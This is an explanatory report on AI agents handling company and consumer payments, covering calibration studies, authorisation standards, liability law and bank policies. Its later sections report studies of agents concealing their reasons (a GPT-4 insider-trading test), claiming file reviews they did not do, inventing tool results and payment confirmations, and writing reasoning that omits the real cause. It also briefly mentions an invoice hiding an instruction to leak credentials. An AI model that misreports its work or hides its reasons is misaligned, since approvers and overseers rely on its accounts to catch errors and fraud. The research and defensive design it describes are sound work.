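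*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six newer models on research in a simulated folder of credit memos, mandates and committee minutes. Each model answered 41 questions three times, first with only the relevant documents and then with many irrelevant ones added. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5% and was right 82.9% of the time. Claude Fable 5's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely. On answers where it stated 90% or more, its average confidence was 94.5% and it was right 94.8% of the time. With the irrelevant documents added, its average confidence on such answers was 93.5% and it was right 88.9% of the time.

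In the larger folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers that included a numerical confidence put it at 80% or more. A later review found that the grading software had marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, and provisional regrading lowers that share to about half. The size of each model's gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore uncertain. The models also tended to fail on the same questions, despite coming from six different developers, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it appears.

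Stated confidence contains some information. In *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025), two models were right on 70% and 75% of the answers they called confident, compared with 38% and 55% of the rest. In *ICBCBench* (2026), several systems built to research financial questions, including Grok-3-deepsearch, did much worse, with calibration errors above 80%. A system can hardly have an error that large unless it claims near-certainty and is wrong most of the time.

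Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026) point out in *FinBench* that a model slightly better than chance will lose money over time if it is consistently overconfident and the trader sizes positions by its confidence. Suppose a trade either doubles the stake or loses it, and the model is right 52% of the time. The Kelly rule, a common formula, stakes 2*p* − 1 of the fund's capital, where *p* is the probability of winning. At 52%, the stake is 4%. If the model states 60%, the stake rises to 20%, and the fund shrinks by about 1.2% per trade in the long run.

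A company that uses confidence only to choose which trades to review doesn't have this problem, because it only needs the figures to rank the trades correctly. *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (2026) treats ranking and sizing as separate uses for this reason. Lowering all the confidence figures can make them safe for sizing trades, but it can't improve the ranking if the order stays the same.

### Measurements of agents elsewhere

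The clearest measurements of whole tasks come from programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent running on the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the chance that it worked:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
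| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, and a supplier payment is usually easier than these repairs, but the effect of seeing finished work still applies. Estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made afterwards, though the differences were too small to be conclusive. Seeing a plausible repair may have raised the reviewing agent's confidence. During the work, confidence usually fell for GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

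Telling the reviewing agent to look for faults reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but for GPT-5.2 Codex it lowered the estimates for both good and bad repairs. Recalibrating the original estimates against known results worked better for that model and cut the expected calibration error to 0.01. However, recalibration could not show which repairs would fail.

Calibration also depends on how hard the task is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested 11 models and found them overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A good record on routine invoices is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the same agent on an unusual one. Forecasting is a hard task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) gave five models 300 questions from a prediction market, and only one beat a forecaster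 who used base rates alone. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the five, and 0.395 for a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length.

The agent's tools can also affect its confidence. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), access to web search made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less overconfident. Code gives a definite result, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. A treasury agent that finds the supplier's website may become more confident in the payment without learning anything about the bank account.

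### Words, ranges and named gaps

A confidence percentage is useful when the company has enough similar past cases to test it against. Without them, it is better to describe the evidence in terms an approver can verify, such as "confirmed by phone", "from one document" or "not checked". Words such as "likely" are as hard to verify as an untested percentage, and readers also interpret them differently.

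For quantities, a range is often better than a single estimate. The treasury agent's latest balance, from Monday evening, is 260,000 euros. The company needs 230,000 euros in the account to pay the invoice and keep its minimum of 50,000. If the agent gave only its best estimate of the current balance, 240,000 euros, that would suggest there is enough. If it gives an 80% range of 160,000 to 255,000 euros, the approver can see that the account may well fall short.

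An agent could avoid misses by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Ghosh and Devarakonda use the Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses. Lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the true value falls outside the range. If the balance turns out to be 150,000 euros, the range, which is 95,000 euros wide, misses by 10,000 euros and scores 95,000 + 10 × 10,000 = 195,000.

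Better calibration can't make up for missing information. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) shows this using invented credit memos for which the researchers can calculate the exact probability of default. In one memo, the visible facts about a healthcare company in a recession imply a 12.3% probability of default. The best yes-or-no prediction is therefore that the company won't default, which is wrong for 12.3% of such companies. Hiding more facts raises this error rate, and only more information can reduce it, so a disclosure should identify what information is missing.

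When an agent discloses that it does not know something, it should include the missing fact, its effect on the decision and a way to obtain it. For the 180,000-euro payment, the disclosure might read: "Nobody has confirmed the new account with the supplier. If the account belongs to a criminal, the company will lose the whole amount. A call to the number on file since 2023 would settle this, and the invoice is not due until Friday." The call would take a few minutes. Based on the agent's own estimate of a 95% chance that the account is the supplier's, paying without calling carries an expected loss of 9,000 euros.

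An approver can't tell from a single percentage what to do about the agent's doubt. Lin and colleagues explain that an unclear instruction calls for asking the user, while a missing fact calls for searching or asking someone who knows. The percentage also doesn't show whether the company could undo a mistake.

Naming a specific gap can be more useful to a reader than giving only a probability. In two code reviews reported by Kaddour and colleagues, one agent gave a small repair to a library catalogue an 85% chance of working. Another, told to look for faults, gave it 25% and explained that a later part of the program would still leave out the new field. The repair failed. An engineer could have checked that explanation by reading the code, but not either percentage.

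Agents can also name too many gaps. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) asked models to find errors planted in the financial statements of 43 large US companies. In nine of 14 complete runs, the models flagged 95–100% of the error-free statements. To keep warnings useful, the company can require the agent to leave out any gap that could not change the decision, and can count how many of the agent's warnings turn out to matter.

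### The case against showing confidence

A company could reasonably leave percentages out of its disclosures. A figure such as 97.3% implies a precision that almost no company can support, since even a sample of 200 payments is too small to distinguish 97% from 95%. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measurement method can change which confidence signal looks better, even when the answers are the same. A high figure may also make an approver less careful.

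Once an agent states its confidence as a number, someone is also likely to turn that number into a threshold, which can look like a control without stopping any wrong answers. In Sánchez's test, when the folder held only the relevant documents, a company that accepted every answer with a stated confidence of 90% or more would have accepted all 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, including the 21 that the grader marked wrong.

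The same rule would have worked better for Claude Fable 5. It would have accepted 97 answers, five of them wrong, and sent 26 to a reviewer, eight of them wrong. The reviewer would have seen about a fifth of the answers but well over half of the errors. Leaving out the confidence figures would lose that information, so it is better to test them for each model before anyone relies on them.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) sets out how to do this for documents. A single score should measure confidence that all the critical facts are correct, which avoids combining separate figures. The company chooses a threshold on one set of past cases and tests it on another, unused set. If no threshold keeps both errors and the reviewers' workload within the company's limits, the system does not qualify for automatic processing, and the company must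 not relax the limits after seeing the test errors. A model update calls for a new test, as it does with payment limits.

On the approver's screen, a track record such as "388 of the last 400 payments with this score were correct" is more informative than a bare percentage because it also shows how much evidence is behind the rate. For recently changed bank accounts, the company may have only a dozen past cases, too few to support any percentage. The disclosure should then leave the number out and put the missing call-back at the top.

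## Naming the approver and proving the authority to act

Once the supplier has confirmed the new account by phone, the 180,000-euro payment still needs two approvals. Anyone who later relies on them needs to know who approved, whether the company allowed those people to approve this payment, and what exactly they agreed to. With invented names and limits, the disclosure might state:

| Item | In the example |
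|---|---|
| Preparer | The treasury agent, under its own account |
| People who may approve | Ms Keller, treasurer, up to 250,000 euros; Mr Novak, financial controller, up to 200,000 euros |
| Type of approval | For this payment only, not under a mandate |
| Approvals so far | Ms Keller, Wednesday 11:00 |
| Overrides | None |
| Expiry | Friday 17:00, or any earlier change to the payee, account or amount |

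An entry such as "approved by Treasury" would be insufficient, because software can't enforce a two-approver rule unless it can check that the approvers are different people. If a manager had waived the call-back, the overrides row would contain the details.

### Identity, authority and consent

A valid approval requires identity, authority and consent, and any one of them can be missing when the other two are present. Identity means the person using Ms Keller's account is Ms Keller, not a thief with her phone and passcode. Authority means the company allows her to approve a payment of this kind and size. If her limit were 100,000 euros, she would be consenting to this invoice without the authority to approve it. Consent means she agreed to this payment on these terms. If she approves a transfer to the supplier's old account and the agent sends the money to the new one, she has not consented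 to that payment, even if her identity and authority are confirmed.

An agent has its own identity but acts on someone else's authority. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whether a payment firm authenticates the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority when an agent pays. The record should show which agent sent the order and on whose behalf. If the agent logs in with Ms Keller's password, the bank's records will show that she personally made every payment, including the ones she never saw.

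Authority can also lapse between approval and execution, for example when an approver changes jobs. The payment system should therefore check the approver's authority again when it releases the payment, along with the balance and the bank account.

### A click in the agent's window and a grant from a server

Suppose the agent asks in its chat window whether to send the 180,000 euros, and Ms Keller clicks "Yes". The agent's own software records the click and sends the order, so the payment system has only the agent's claim that somebody approved. That claim may be false, as when Muse Glimmer recorded an approval that nobody had given. Even if Ms Keller did click "Yes", the agent could still send a different amount.

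*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft, known as AIMS (Agent Identity Management System), states that confirmations inside an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". After version 03 appeared in July 2026, an IETF working group adopted the draft and, by September, had replaced it with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Zhao (2026) reports in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the first working-group version keeps the sentence about confirmations. The standard is still a work in progress and imposes no legal duty.

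AIMS builds on OAuth, the widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing her password. An authorisation server, which the agent does not control, decides what the agent may do and issues a signed grant. For the supplier's invoice, this could work as follows:

1. The agent sends the proposed order to the authorisation server.
2. The server sends a notification to Ms Keller's phone with the payee, the account number and the amount.
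3. She signs in, preferably with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and approves.
4. The server issues a grant for that payee, account and amount, valid until Friday at 17:00.
5. The payment system verifies the server's signature, compares the grant with the order and releases the payment only if they match.

Mr Novak's approval follows the same route, and the payment system waits for both grants.

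The draft also forbids giving the language model access to the credentials. Otherwise, a criminal could hide an instruction in an invoice telling the model to reveal or use them.

Adopting AIMS doesn't guarantee all of this, because the draft leaves the policy to each organisation. A grant could permit "payments" for an hour, and Ms Keller's one approval would then cover any number of transfers. Kasselman and colleagues do describe transaction tokens, which become invalid if someone changes the amount, but mainly for passing a request between the parts of a service after the agent has called it. They also concede that the phone-approval protocol they recommend fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a task. The company therefore has to write its own rule that each grant must name the payee, account and amount, following the same principle as dynamic linking.

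Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose policy requires a person to approve every external email that has an attachment. For one email, the authorisation server recorded a user's approval of the recipient and the exact file at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway delivered that file four seconds later. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation in the chat window under the same user's name, but the server recorded no approval. If the server's log is complete, the second email broke the policy. The user may well have wanted to send it, but without a server record, nobody outside the agent's software can confirm that he agreed.

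### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Proving authority is harder in shopping, because the merchant, the card issuer and the buyer's agent belong to different organisations and have no common authorisation server. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead uses signed documents that each organisation can check for itself. In April 2026, Google published a new version that allows agents to buy while the user is absent (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is now drawing on AP2 and a related Mastercard scheme to develop its own standards.

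AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers how much it pays, to whom and with which card. When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The merchant signs a checkout, which lists the goods and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout.
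3. A "trusted surface" shows the terms to the user, who approves and signs them. This is ordinary software, such as a wallet screen, and AP2 does not allow a language model to run it.
4. The credential provider, which supplies the card details, checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential for this purchase. The card network may check the mandate too.
5. The merchant checks that the checkout mandate matches the checkout it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this purchase.
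6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, whether they accept or refuse.

If the agent raises the price after the user has signed, the hash no longer matches and the merchant must refuse.

The protection depends heavily on step 3. In the example in AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a user buys a rabbit for $150. The agent's request contains the text for the confirmation screen and, separately, the payment data for the mandate. Both show $150, but the agent supplies both, so the user could read one amount and sign another. To prevent this, the trusted surface should compare the two or, better, build the screen from the payment data.

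Under AP2, either the user or the company that provides her agent may sign a mandate. In one model, the user signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer. In the other, the provider obtains her consent on its own screen and signs with its own key, so the merchant has only the provider's assurance that she consented. An approval record should therefore name both the signer and the person they signed for.

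#### When the user is absent

If the user wants the agent to buy concert tickets at three in the morning, she can't sign the final checkout, so she signs "open" mandates beforehand. These set constraints, such as the permitted merchants and items. They also contain an expiry time and the agent's public key, which lets others verify the agent's signature. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses its matching private key to sign "closed" mandates for the actual purchase. The merchant and the credential provider receive both versions and check that the purchase is within the user's constraints. If they don't recognise a constraint, they must treat it as failed.

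The user now signs a set of limits rather than a particular purchase. A merchant can verify that a ticket costs less than the $200 limit, but not that the user would have accepted a seat behind a pillar.

An agent could also use an open mandate for more than one purchase. AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one, and the agent is supposed to reduce what remains of a mandate after each purchase. Both rules depend on the agent's side complying. Two merchants that receive the same mandate at the same moment can't see each other's transactions, so the credential provider or the network should keep its own running total, as with cumulative limits in treasury.

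### Mastercard's and Visa's schemes

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft at version 0.1, is compatible with AP2 and has a similar chain of signatures, with explicit lifetimes:

| Document | Signer | Content | Approximate lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity and card, and the key on her device | 1 year |
| Layer 2, user present | User's device | The final purchase and payment | 15 minutes |
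| Layer 2, user absent | User's device | Her limits and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Layer 3, only if the user is absent | Agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final purchase, for the merchant | 5 minutes |

The network and the merchant each see only the part they need, and a shared code shows that the two parts belong to the same purchase.

One of Mastercard's examples is an instruction to buy a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software can check the amount and the shop, but brand, colour and size are only descriptive, so a $250 racket in the wrong size could pass every check. The chain can show that the agent stayed within the limits software can test, but not that it did what the user asked. The draft also leaves dispute resolution to others.

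Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps merchants distinguish approved agents from other bots. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs each request, and the merchant verifies the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* explains that the merchant also checks Visa's registry of approved agents. The agent can include payment details, along with data that helps the merchant recognise the customer.

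The Legal Context Protocol, an outside project that analyses such schemes, notes that the same key signs the request, the customer data and the payment data. If so, the signatures prove which agent is acting for the customer but give no separate proof that she agreed. Visa deals with consent through its network rules instead. An analysis of US payment law on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, reports that agent providers must register with Visa, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce her limits and keep records. In a dispute, the evidence of consent would then come mostly from the provider, which has an interest in the outcome.

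Like dynamic linking, these signatures don't protect a payer who has already accepted a criminal's account as the supplier's.

### What a company's own mandate should record

A company can use the same design for routine supplier payments. When the treasury agent pays under a mandate, the disclosure or log entry should show who granted the mandate and when, which account and amount it permits, how much of the allowance remains, and when the mandate expires. The mandate should include the account number as well as the supplier's name, so that a change in the supplier file can't redirect the payments.

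Nobody should be able to authorize through a mandate what they could not approve directly. Suppose a clerk who may approve payments of up to 5,000 euros sets up a mandate for 4,000 euros a month over two years. Each payment is within her limit, but she has committed the company to 96,000 euros. The company should compare the mandate's total with her limit.

A mandate must also be quick to withdraw. Under a 30-day mandate, an agent can keep paying for weeks after the person who set the limits has changed her mind, unless the payment system checks the mandate's status before each payment.

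### Who bears the loss under US law

Suppose a consumer tells an agent to spend at most $300 and it spends $900. Whether she can get the money back from her bank depends mainly on how the agent paid. The Mondaq analysis sets out the position in the US:

| Payment | Main law | Position when the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| From a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The law presumes that the consumer authorised the transfer if she gave the agent her credentials |
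| By consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| By wire transfer, or any commercial payment order | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The order binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

"Apparent authority" means that the agent reasonably appeared to have permission, even if it did not. A merchant who sees valid card details and an ordinary order will usually have no reason to suspect a $300 limit. The cardholder can still dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the loss. The bank-account rule gives her no similar right to dispute. A consumer who lets an agent shop for her is therefore better off giving it a credit card than her bank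 login.

The rule for companies is even stricter. If the treasury company has agreed with its bank that two digital approvals are enough, and the agent produces both, the company will probably have to bear the 180,000 euro loss. The bank has no duty to know that the company's internal rules also required a call-back. The company also cannot easily blame an outsider, because it installed the agent and gave it access.

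US law leaves the dispute between the user and the agent's provider open. Courts would have to apply general principles of agency and contract to what the user said, how the agent understood it and what records exist. In an example from Mondaq, an agent books a flight within every limit the traveller set but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. If the agent had disclosed the one-hour connection before the purchase and the traveller had approved it, she would find it hard to claim later that the agent had exceeded its authority.

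### Who bears the loss in the EU and the UK

European law is more favourable to consumers by default. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), on which the UK's rules are based, the payment firm generally has to refund a payment the customer did not authorise. The customer may have to cover a small fixed amount, or the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. Businesses can agree to less protection in their contracts.

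The rules don't make clear whether a payment is unauthorised when a customer sets up an agent properly and the agent then exceeds her limit. Solicitors Journal reports that no specific guidance covers an agent that orders too much, pays the wrong merchant or misreads an instruction. It suggests the customer might authenticate once, when she sets up the agent, or put a merchant on her list of trusted beneficiaries. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) adds the option of using tokens with a limited scope and lifetime to show that the user has already authenticated. It also warns that no current rule explicitly covers authentication by anything other than a person, so firms may need to ask their regulator.

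For fraud, Freshfields looks to the UK's rules on authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The sending firm must reimburse the consumer in most cases, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm pays half. Regulators might treat fraud involving agents similarly. The analogy is reasonable when a forged invoice deceives an agent. It is much weaker when an agent overspends at an honest shop, because there is no fraud and the shop has delivered what the agent ordered. Similar rules would also do little for the treasury company, which is not a consumer and stands to lose about twice the cap.

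### The banks' principles and their October decisions

Banks have also complained about this uncertainty. On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for purchases by agents. According to PYMNTS, the principles are meant to keep payments safe and give customers and merchants choice and control over how they pay and get paid. The banks described the allocation of liability as unclear and inefficient, and said that dispute processes leave out some of the parties involved. They also warned that agent providers might favour payment methods with weaker safeguards. Under the US rules, the payment method can determine who bears the loss, so an agent should disclose the method before paying.

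In October, several large US banks acted individually. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* describes four decisions:

- *JPMorgan Chase* will not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts, as its chief executive Jamie Dimon announced on 13 October. From 1 January 2027, its terms will also provide that a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does.
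- *Charles Schwab* blocks unauthorised agents that try to move clients' money, which happens 10 to 20 times a week. It is developing connections that let agents read information but not make payments.
- *Citigroup* does not allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or to transact on its digital platforms.
- *Wells Fargo* has not imposed an outright block. Under terms effective from 24 November, customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank treats every transaction an agent initiates as authorised by the customer.

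The first three still let some outside services read account data with the customer's permission, or are preparing to. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that Bank of America, which signed the September principles, is writing liability rules with agent developers. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a person to authorise any transfer of money out of an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

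Banks have a strong security argument for blocking AI agents from customer accounts. The law firm Hunton points out that an agent using a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. But banks do not yet have much evidence of harm. Although some agents reportedly exceeded their users' instructions, Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed report of a customer losing money.

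Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle cash from current accounts that pay about 0.1% to alternatives that pay 3.3% or more. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would gain at least $320 a year. Hunton cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks a total of $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is building its own cash-sweeping tool. A bank worried only about security could accept agents that have their own identity and a signed, limited mandate, so whether a bank accepts such agents will be a fair test of its motives.

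The new terms at JPMorgan and Wells Fargo settle by contract whether a customer has consented to an agent's transfer. Suppose a customer tells her agent to move no more than $500, and it moves $5,000. The bank never sees her limit, which exists only in the agent's app, and under these terms it can treat the whole transfer as hers. But US law does not let a contract waive a consumer's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. Once she has told the bank that the agent may no longer act for her, the bank may no longer be able to treat the agent's later transfers as hers. Hunton therefore advises banks to make sure they can act on such a notice, for example by recording the agent's name and resetting the customer's credentials.

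US regulators may still decide some of this. A court has blocked the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2024 rule on access to account data, and the Bureau is reconsidering the rule, including who counts as a consumer's authorised representative.

### Whether a named approver merely takes the blame

Ms Keller might reasonably object to having her name on the disclosure. She didn't choose the agent, write its instructions or decide which facts it shows her. But if the payment goes to a criminal, the record will show her name beside the word "approved", and the company can call the loss her mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it.

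Zhao notes that even a complete set of grants and logs can't establish what an approver understood or who is legally responsible. At Citibank in 2020, three people approved the Revlon payment, and all of them misunderstood the same screen. Their names were accurate, but an auditor could learn very little from them about why the money left the bank.

Leaving out the approvers' names would still be worse, because the company couldn't verify that two different people approved the payment, that each had the authority to do so, or that neither had changed the supplier's bank details. An unnamed approver also has less power to stop a payment, because the company can't tell whose refusal counts.

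Besides the approver, the record should identify who set the agent's payment limit, who decided what the approval screen displays, who approved the last model update and who waived any rule. In the UK, senior managers at financial firms are already responsible for understanding and reducing the risks in their areas, including those from AI. Freshfields reports that a parliamentary committee has asked the Financial Conduct Authority for practical guidance on what this requires of them.

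The company should then judge Ms Keller by what she could see and do. If the disclosure left out the changed account, whoever designed it is mainly at fault. If the change was at the top of the page and she approved without a call-back, she has something to explain, though less if the company gave her 30 seconds for each payment. Approvers may be inattentive even when they have time, but the company can at least make sure she can refuse. If she needs her manager's permission to hold a payment until Friday, the manager is the real approver, and the disclosure should name him.

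## Whether the agent's account is true

The company can judge Ms Keller by what the disclosure showed her, but the disclosure itself may be false. For the 180,000-euro invoice, this could happen in four ways:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent misreads a balance of 206,000 euros on a scanned statement as 260,000 | The bank's own figure |
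| Invented data | The balance query fails, and the agent states 260,000 euros anyway | The failed query in the tool records |
| False claim about work | The agent reports a call-back that nobody made | The phone system's call log |
| Concealed reason | The agent pays early because an email pressed it to, but cites a discount | The stored email, if somebody compares it with the stated reason |

The company could lose the same amount either way, but the remedies differ. Better document-reading software prevents some misread balances, but it doesn't stop an agent from reporting a call that nobody made.

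A company usually can't establish whether an agent meant to mislead, and for most purposes it doesn't have to. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) counts a report as an overclaim whenever the agent's own tool records contradict it.

Users do notice some false reports from agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' accounts of agent failures and found that the agent misreported its own actions in 679 of them (10.3%). In a further 3.2%, the agent misdescribed the state of the system it was working in. These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport, and they leave out false reports that users never noticed.

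### A trading model that hid its reason

The best-known demonstration of an AI model concealing its reason for an action involves a trade. In 2023 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had GPT-4 manage a simulated investment portfolio. The model was told in messages that the firm was doing badly and needed better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger, although management had made clear that it disapproved of insider trading.

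In many runs the model bought the shares anyway. It then told its manager that market conditions had justified the trade, and often kept to that story when the manager asked directly about the merger.

Apollo designed the situation to be tempting, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents conceal their reasons in ordinary work, and GPT-4 is several generations old. But the manager would be in the same position today. The trade was real and the stated reason was plausible. The evidence against that reason was in the colleague's message and the model's private notes, and the report included neither. A company that wants to investigate such a case later has to keep the messages its agent received as well as the ones it sent.

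### Books that would not reconcile

The models in AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the New York research team Penrose Labs, produced inaccurate accounts even though nobody tempted them to. Penrose gave them a year of a real software company's financial data and had them close the books each month. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but the gap grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, as the year went on.

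Some models put transactions in the wrong category. Some recorded transactions before they had correctly interpreted the source data, and then had trouble fixing the resulting errors. Once enough errors had built up, they stopped correcting them, which led to more.

Most of this looks like honest error, but a reader would have trouble spotting the mistakes because a balance sheet that is 15% wrong can look as tidy as a correct one. A bookkeeper who can't explain a difference of 4,000 euros normally puts it in a suspense account, a temporary account for unexplained amounts, where the next person will find it. An agent should do the same and state the amount in its disclosure.

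Models have become much better at accounting. Chun, finance chief of DualEntry, which sells AI accounting software, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.2% on the company's test of 101 accounting tasks, the highest of the 19 models tested, compared with 39.8% for GPT-4. The test measured accuracy, not whether the models admitted their errors.

Even a better model's summary may not match its own work. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* reports that in FinBalance, the reconciliation benchmark, the balance sheets models reported differed significantly from those the researchers calculated from the models' own entries. Ledger software avoids this mismatch by adding up the entries itself.

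### Stated reasons and real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out the real reason for a payment. Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model the same question twice, once with a hint planted in the material, such as a note that gives an answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably drove the choice, and faithful reasoning would include it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it.

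Some written reasoning is still informative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points to evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. On easier questions, a model may reach its answer early and then write further reasoning that has no effect on it. Another study, summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026), found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other models, though it used only one type of hint. *Lie to Me* also describes work that separates faithfulness from "monitorability", because a model can appear faithful while leaving out the factor that mattered most.

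Deciding to pay a routine invoice takes very little reasoning, so the agent's stated reason is weak evidence of why it decided to pay. Tracing a 900,000-euro difference through a ledger takes many steps, so the steps the agent writes down are more likely to be the ones that produced the result.

A company can run the hint test on its own agent. It could take 100 past invoices that the agent held, add the line "urgent, please pay today" to each, and run them again in a copy of its systems. Suppose the agent now pays 20 of them and mentions the urgency in only four of its explanations. In the other 16, the stated reason leaves out what probably changed the decision. The company should run both versions of each invoice several times, since an agent's decisions can vary even when nothing has changed.

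### Work that agents report but did not do

An agent's claims about what it did are easier to test than the reasons it gives, because software records what the agent opened and ran. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five tasks that required reading every file in a folder, such as checking a payments service's code before release. All the files fit into each model's working memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the model saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

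By that generous standard, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap, and in the rest it admitted that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues treat both the false claims and the silent omissions as misleading. The results for five of the models were:

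| Model | Runs with at least one skipped file | Misleading share of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 95% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that read something from every file missed 32.4% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted they had not covered every file missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers knew that someone had to check the files again.

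Splitting the work among several agents didn't make the reports more honest. When the researchers required the main agent to delegate, the agents covered more files, but 83–100% of the still incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues also quote Anthropic acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. A treasury agent that delegates the call-back to another agent could therefore report it as done because the other agent said so.

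The five tasks were designed to be demanding and involved no payments, so the percentages don't carry over directly. But checking 40 invoices before a payment run is a similarly long and repetitive job. The prompts also included a request that the agents explain the scope of their reviews, so a company can't expect to solve the problem by adding the same request to its instructions.

Agents can make the same kind of false claim about payments. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent booking travel clicked "Pay" and reported seeing a message that the payment was complete. No such message had appeared, but the agent continued as if it had. An agent that did this in a company's treasury might mark an invoice as paid when the supplier had not been paid.

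### Values that a tool never returned

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose tools returned nothing usable. In one example, a user asks for an account balance, and the banking tool replies "ok" but sends garbled characters instead of a number. The agent can report the problem, make up a balance of $4,182.30, or falsely say that it isn't allowed to look up balances.

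The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, on 688 questions about fictional bank accounts, stock levels, flights and similar records. The model gave a dishonest answer 14.1% of the time. Almost everything depended on whether the tool had signalled the failure:

| Reply from the tool | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Error or timeout | 0% |
| "Ok", but the value is out of date or unavailable | 18.6% |
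| "Ok", but the value is garbled | 23.3% |
| "Ok", but the value is blacked out | 45.3% |

The researchers also count it as fabrication when a model repeats the garbled text as if it were the balance. An approver would spot that at once, but she would be less likely to notice if the agent had read missing data as zero and reported, for instance, that no payments were outstanding.

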